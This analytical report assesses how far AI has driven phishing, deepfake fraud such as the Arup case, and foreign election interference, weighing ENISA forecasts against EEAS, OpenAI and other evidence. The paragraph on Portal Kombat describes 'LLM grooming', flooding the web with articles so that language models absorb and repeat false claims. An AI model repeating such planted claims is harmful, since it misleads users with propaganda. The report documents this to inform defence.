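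In 2025 Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent 108 older volunteers phishing emails written by popular chatbots, and about 11% clicked. The test shows that such emails can work, but it didn't compare them with emails written by people.

Both results are far above the 1.4% median for email in Verizon's simulations. Those simulations are ordinary company exercises with different people and messages, so the gap does not measure the effect of AI either. It does suggest that the 54% click rate should not be applied to phishing emails in general. A victim who clicks also still has to enter a password or send money.

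### The Arup fraud

The most famous deepfake fraud began in January 2024 with a message to a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office. The message seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing.

The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call. The chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared to be on it, and they looked and sounded real enough to overcome the employee's doubts. As instructed, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, totalling HK$200 million (more than $25 million). The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police made the case public in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

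KnowBe4 says the faces on the call were "pre-recorded deepfake videos" and that both the invitation and the payment instructions came by email. Because the junior employee only had to listen to senior people talk, the fraudsters did not need a deepfake that could hold a conversation. In 2023, ENISA had expected that technology to arrive soon. A phone call to the chief financial officer on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

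### Has deepfake fraud become common and cheap?

Arup's loss remains unusual. The FBI linked just over $30 million of BEC losses to AI in 2025, counting both AI-written emails and cloned voices. A single loss the size of Arup's would have made up most of that sum. Some companies may not have reported their losses or noticed the deepfake, but these figures are no evidence that frauds on this scale have become routine.

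ENISA's own later evidence is thin. ETL 2025 says that criminals use deepfakes in phone scams and impersonation fraud. It cites, among other sources, a February 2024 CNN story about the Hong Kong case, which happened before that edition's reporting period began.

In 2023 ENISA expected AI attacks to be targeted, specialised and "high cost". That is now plainly wrong for text. Heiding and colleagues' tool automated the research and writing that used to make spear phishing expensive, and the services that criminals rent have made the rest of a phishing campaign cheaper too. Faking still images is also cheap. In 2024 KnowBe4 hired a software engineer called "Kyle", who turned out to be part of a North Korean scheme to place fake employees in companies. He had a false CV, a stolen social security number and a photo altered with AI, and he tried to install malware as soon as his new laptop was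 on. The company isolated his account before he could access any data.

The 2023 view has held up better for video. The Arup fraudsters prepared fakes of several people for one company, and the payoff justified the work. In March 2025 KnowBe4 still wrote that organisations would "soon" face fake participants in online meetings, the word ENISA had used for real-time deepfakes about a year and a half earlier. But the losses are weak evidence of what the fakes cost to make, and the FBI warns that synthetic content is becoming easier to produce.

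Attacks also require work beyond the technology. KnowBe4 notes that tricking a software engineer with a fake coding test takes background research and preparation, which criminals are not always willing to do. Of the 512 phishing emails about job applications that the company examined, 52% went to shared mailboxes, where whoever was most interested might open them.

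## Did AI become a large part of election interference and foreign information manipulation?

EEAS (2026) found AI in 27% of the foreign manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025, compared with roughly 8% the year before, so ENISA's 2024 description of AI use as "limited" no longer fits. But most of the AI material that investigators found had a small audience, and the campaigns that spread furthest did so mainly by getting real people to pass their stories on.

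### The two election recordings in ETL 2024

In 2024, ENISA warned about the "massive distribution" of fake narratives and gave two recordings as examples, citing CNN for one and Microsoft for the other.

The CNN case matches Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The recording was hard to respond to because it came out during the 48-hour campaign silence. At the time, Meta's rules on manipulated media covered video but not audio.

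Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points. Nobody has shown that the deepfake swung the election, although some commentators concluded that it did. No reliable count exists of how many voters heard or believed the clip. Its maker is unknown, so it may not have been foreign interference.

The Microsoft case is from Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. On election day, a Chinese network known as Spamouflage posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and had made no such statement. Microsoft judged that the voice was probably AI-generated and said this was the first time it had seen a state-linked group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the recordings before many people had heard them.

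The Slovak clip was a single, well-timed fake and the Taiwanese one barely spread, so neither is a good example of mass distribution. They do show that by early 2024, people who wanted to interfere in an election could fake a convincing voice.

### The European elections of June 2024

ENISA had tied its 2023 warning about AI-enabled manipulation to this vote. Three bodies looked at it afterwards, and each counted something different.

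The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, reported that only a few per cent of its members' fact-checks in the months around the vote dealt with AI-generated material. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, counted 11 AI fakes that went viral in the European elections and the French parliamentary elections combined, and found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results.

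The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts incidents of foreign information manipulation. In June 2024 it published a technical report on what Doppelgänger, a Russian network of fake news sites, did during the European election campaign. It recorded 41 AI-related cases worldwide in all of 2024, and only some of them can have targeted the European vote. Because the EEAS monitors selected actors and languages, 41 is a rough upper limit only for the cases in its own sample.

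On these numbers, AI mattered little. The three approaches have different blind spots, and none of them found a wave of AI fakes.

The best objection is that all three are much better at finding fakes that look or sound wrong than at finding AI-written text. If a Russian operator asks a chatbot for fifty comments in good German and posts them under news stories, no fact-checker will review them and none will go viral. This happened to some extent. SAN's *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 attempts to misuse its models, with elections in the European Union among the targets.

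But undetected AI text may not persuade anyone. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first review of influence operations using its models. OpenAI could see what the operators had asked for, so it didn't have to identify AI text from the writing alone. According to The Record, none of the operations scored higher than 2 out of 6 for reach.

CETaS raised a different objection, which is harder to answer. Voters who know that fakes exist may stop believing genuine recordings, and a politician caught on tape can claim the recording was made with AI. CETaS also pointed to smears against candidates and to unlabelled campaign material that parties had made with AI. Counting viral fakes does not measure any of this damage. Measuring it would take repeated surveys of what voters believe and whom they trust.

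The warning therefore did not come true in the sense most readers would have understood, that AI fakes would visibly disrupt a vote. They may still damage trust more slowly, but so far that claim rests mostly on argument rather than measurement.

### AI's share of recorded incidents

AI-related cases rose quickly after the European elections. The EEAS's previous annual report listed 505 incidents for 2024, so 41 AI-related cases come to about 8% of that total. ETL 2025 (Boutemeur et al.) gives a figure for the period in between.

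| Period | Incidents in the sample | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (EEAS) | 505 worldwide | 41 | About 8% |
| July 2024 to June 2025 (ETL 2025) | 86 against EU bodies and member states' institutions | About 12 | 14.3% |
| 2025 (EEAS) | 540 worldwide | 147 | 27% |

The three rows are not independent evidence of a smooth rise, because the EEAS supplied all the data, the periods overlap, and the middle row covers a narrower set of targets. No whole number of cases out of 86 gives 14.3% (12 would be 14.0% and 13 would be 15.1%), so ENISA probably calculated the figure on a smaller base, such as 12 out of 84.

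In her foreword to the EEAS report, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that AI use "has increased exponentially", but two annual figures are not enough to show exponential growth. Incidents without any detected AI fell from 464 to 393, while the total grew by only 7%. If the two samples are at all comparable, operators mostly added AI to the kind of work they were already doing, rather than running many more operations.

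Part of the rise may come from how the EEAS counts AI use. It includes any AI-related technique, such as a cloned voice, a machine translation or an AI-drawn logo on a fake news site. Analysts who have learned to look for these techniques will find more of them. But AI-written text often leaves no trace, so the true share could well be above 27%.

The sample is also skewed towards X, which accounts for 88% of the content the EEAS recorded, partly because most other large platforms restrict access to their data. Eighteen other platforms account for the remaining 12%, so a large campaign that ran mainly on TikTok could be almost absent from the sample.

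"Limited" was a fair word for 2024, when about one in twelve recorded incidents involved AI, but it understates how often operators used AI in 2025. The EEAS itself now describes AI text, audio and video as having moved from experiment to routine. ENISA's summary of ETL 2026 supports this but does not give the share of incidents that involved AI.

"Limited", the EEAS's own word, is more accurate as a description of effect. The EEAS reports that much of the AI material in 2025 was of low quality, that operators preferred quantity, and that few real users engaged with it. Its examples are videos by two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, that average viewers could easily recognise as fake. This finding calls for a little caution because the fakes that analysts catch are likely to be the bad ones. The same analysis describes AI impersonation videos as increasingly credible and gives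 the 2025 Moldovan elections as an example.

### How Doppelgänger works

Doppelgänger was running before ChatGPT came out, so it is possible to see what AI added. Boutemeur and colleagues link it to two Russian firms, Struktura and the Social Design Agency, with reported funding from the Russian state.

The operators register a web address that resembles that of a real newspaper or ministry, copy the site's design and fill the copy with articles hostile to the EU or to Ukraine. They buy advertisements on Meta's platforms and use large numbers of fake accounts to bring readers to the site. When a hosting company or platform shuts down a site or account, they register the same name under a different domain ending, move to another host and open new accounts. The US imposed sanctions on both firms in March 2024, and the UK did so in October. The EU added people connected with the network to its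 own sanctions list in December.

AI helps operators write their content. In its May 2024 review, OpenAI found that Doppelgänger had used its models to translate and edit articles, produce headlines and write comments in several languages. This work previously required people who could write passable French or German. The models did not help with the advertisements, the web addresses or the accounts with no followers. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, argued in an interview carried by LAist that AI increases volume and improves translation, but that operators still struggle to put the content in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

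Other networks have used AI differently. Matryoshka makes videos that impersonate EU institutions, police forces and broadcasters, and reportedly clones voices to make the videos more convincing. In June 2025 it cloned the voice of an EU official for the first time. Green Cicada, a network aligned with China's interests, ran about 5,000 AI-operated accounts on X. That is a large number of accounts, but it doesn't show how many people read their posts.

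Portal Kombat, also called Pravda, is a group of Russian sites that amplified content in 19 of the 86 cases in the ETL 2025 sample, compared with 6 for Doppelgänger. The EEAS suspects it of "LLM grooming", which means publishing large numbers of cheaply produced articles in many languages so that they end up in the training data of language models. A chatbot might then repeat a false claim to someone who has never heard of the sites. If this works, visitor numbers would badly understate the network's influence. The EEAS gives no figure for how often chatbots repeat the claims.

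### The campaigns OpenAI reported in October 2026

For more than two years, nearly all the operations that OpenAI exposed reached few people. As late as August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian fake think tank with copied academic papers and an invented "sovereignty" index that rated Russia favorably. The operation was elaborate, but its audiences seem to have been relatively small.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on two more successful campaigns. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-point scale, where few campaigns score above 2. The scale measures how far a story spreads beyond its starting point, not how many people believed it.

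The Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, operated in Latin America and mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. It centred on the Social Research Center, a supposed research institute led by an invented persona, "Mia Clark". The centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They interviewed experts and wrote reports, and most of the centre's original content seems to have come from them rather than from a chatbot.

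The operators also spread fakes. In one audio clip, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

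Such fakes were a minority of the work, however. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. One of these reports describes the operation that spread furthest. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. A Polish news site reported on the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

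The school event relied mainly on a forged request and an unsuspecting school, and someone could have done the same without AI in 1990, using a letterhead. The operators' reports should be read with caution because OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. However, outside sources confirm the school event and the politician's reaction.

AI played a larger part in the Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines. The operators posed as seven invented journalists and pitched long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, to small and medium-sized outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them under four false names. Not every placement needed an editor's approval, since the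 operators used one persona to post in the open community section of the US site Daily Kos.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. This is close to a natural experiment, because one group used the same tool for two purposes and the output did much better where it could reach an existing audience. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, who could have seen a link but did not necessarily read an article.

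| Operation | What AI produced | What is known of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger, 2024 | Translations, headlines, comments | No more than 2 out of 6 |
| Storm-1516 and Overload, 2025 | Videos, cloned voices | Few real users engaged |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Internal reports, false documents, audio scripts | 5 out of 6; official denials |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Polished text and pitches | 4 out of 6 for the whole campaign; about a dozen outlets |
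| Bogus Bylines, comments | Batches in two languages | Few likes, views or replies |

OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. The company has some interest in that conclusion because it sells the tool. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence, agrees about the Russian campaign but not the Iranian one. He told NPR that AI made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. Linvill is probably right. Although fluent English doesn't create an audience, editors who already have readers will rarely publish an article that isn't fluently written.

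### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the most serious case on the list, because its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the planned run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote.

Boutemeur and colleagues attribute the distortion to Russian-linked operations, including social media campaigns "with AI-driven misinformation". They date the annulment to November, but the court statement they cite is from 6 December. In its ruling, the court refers to undeclared funding and to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, but does not say how much of the material was AI-generated.

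The intelligence documents that Romania declassified two days before the ruling give more detail, mostly about accounts and money. They describe some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. Almost 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done little until those two weeks. The organisers coordinated on Telegram, and one supporter paid TikTok users about $381,000 in a month. Influencers promoted Georgescu without marking their videos as campaign material.

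None of these steps requires AI. An old account can share a genuine video of a candidate, and a paid influencer can speak in their own voice. AI may have written comments or captions, which would have saved a lot of typing across so many accounts, but the documents don't show how much it was used. The published evidence therefore doesn't support calling Romania an AI case. It is also too simple to call the interference purely Russian, because Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him.

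In their chapter on manipulation, Boutemeur and colleagues describe a separate Russian effort, around the Romanian elections, to accuse the EU of trying to manipulate the outcome. They do not mention AI there. In one example, Russia's foreign intelligence service issued a press release claiming that the President of the European Commission had pressed Romania to arrest a far-right politician. Russian and Belarusian state media repeated the claim, and Portal Kombat's sites copied it from them.
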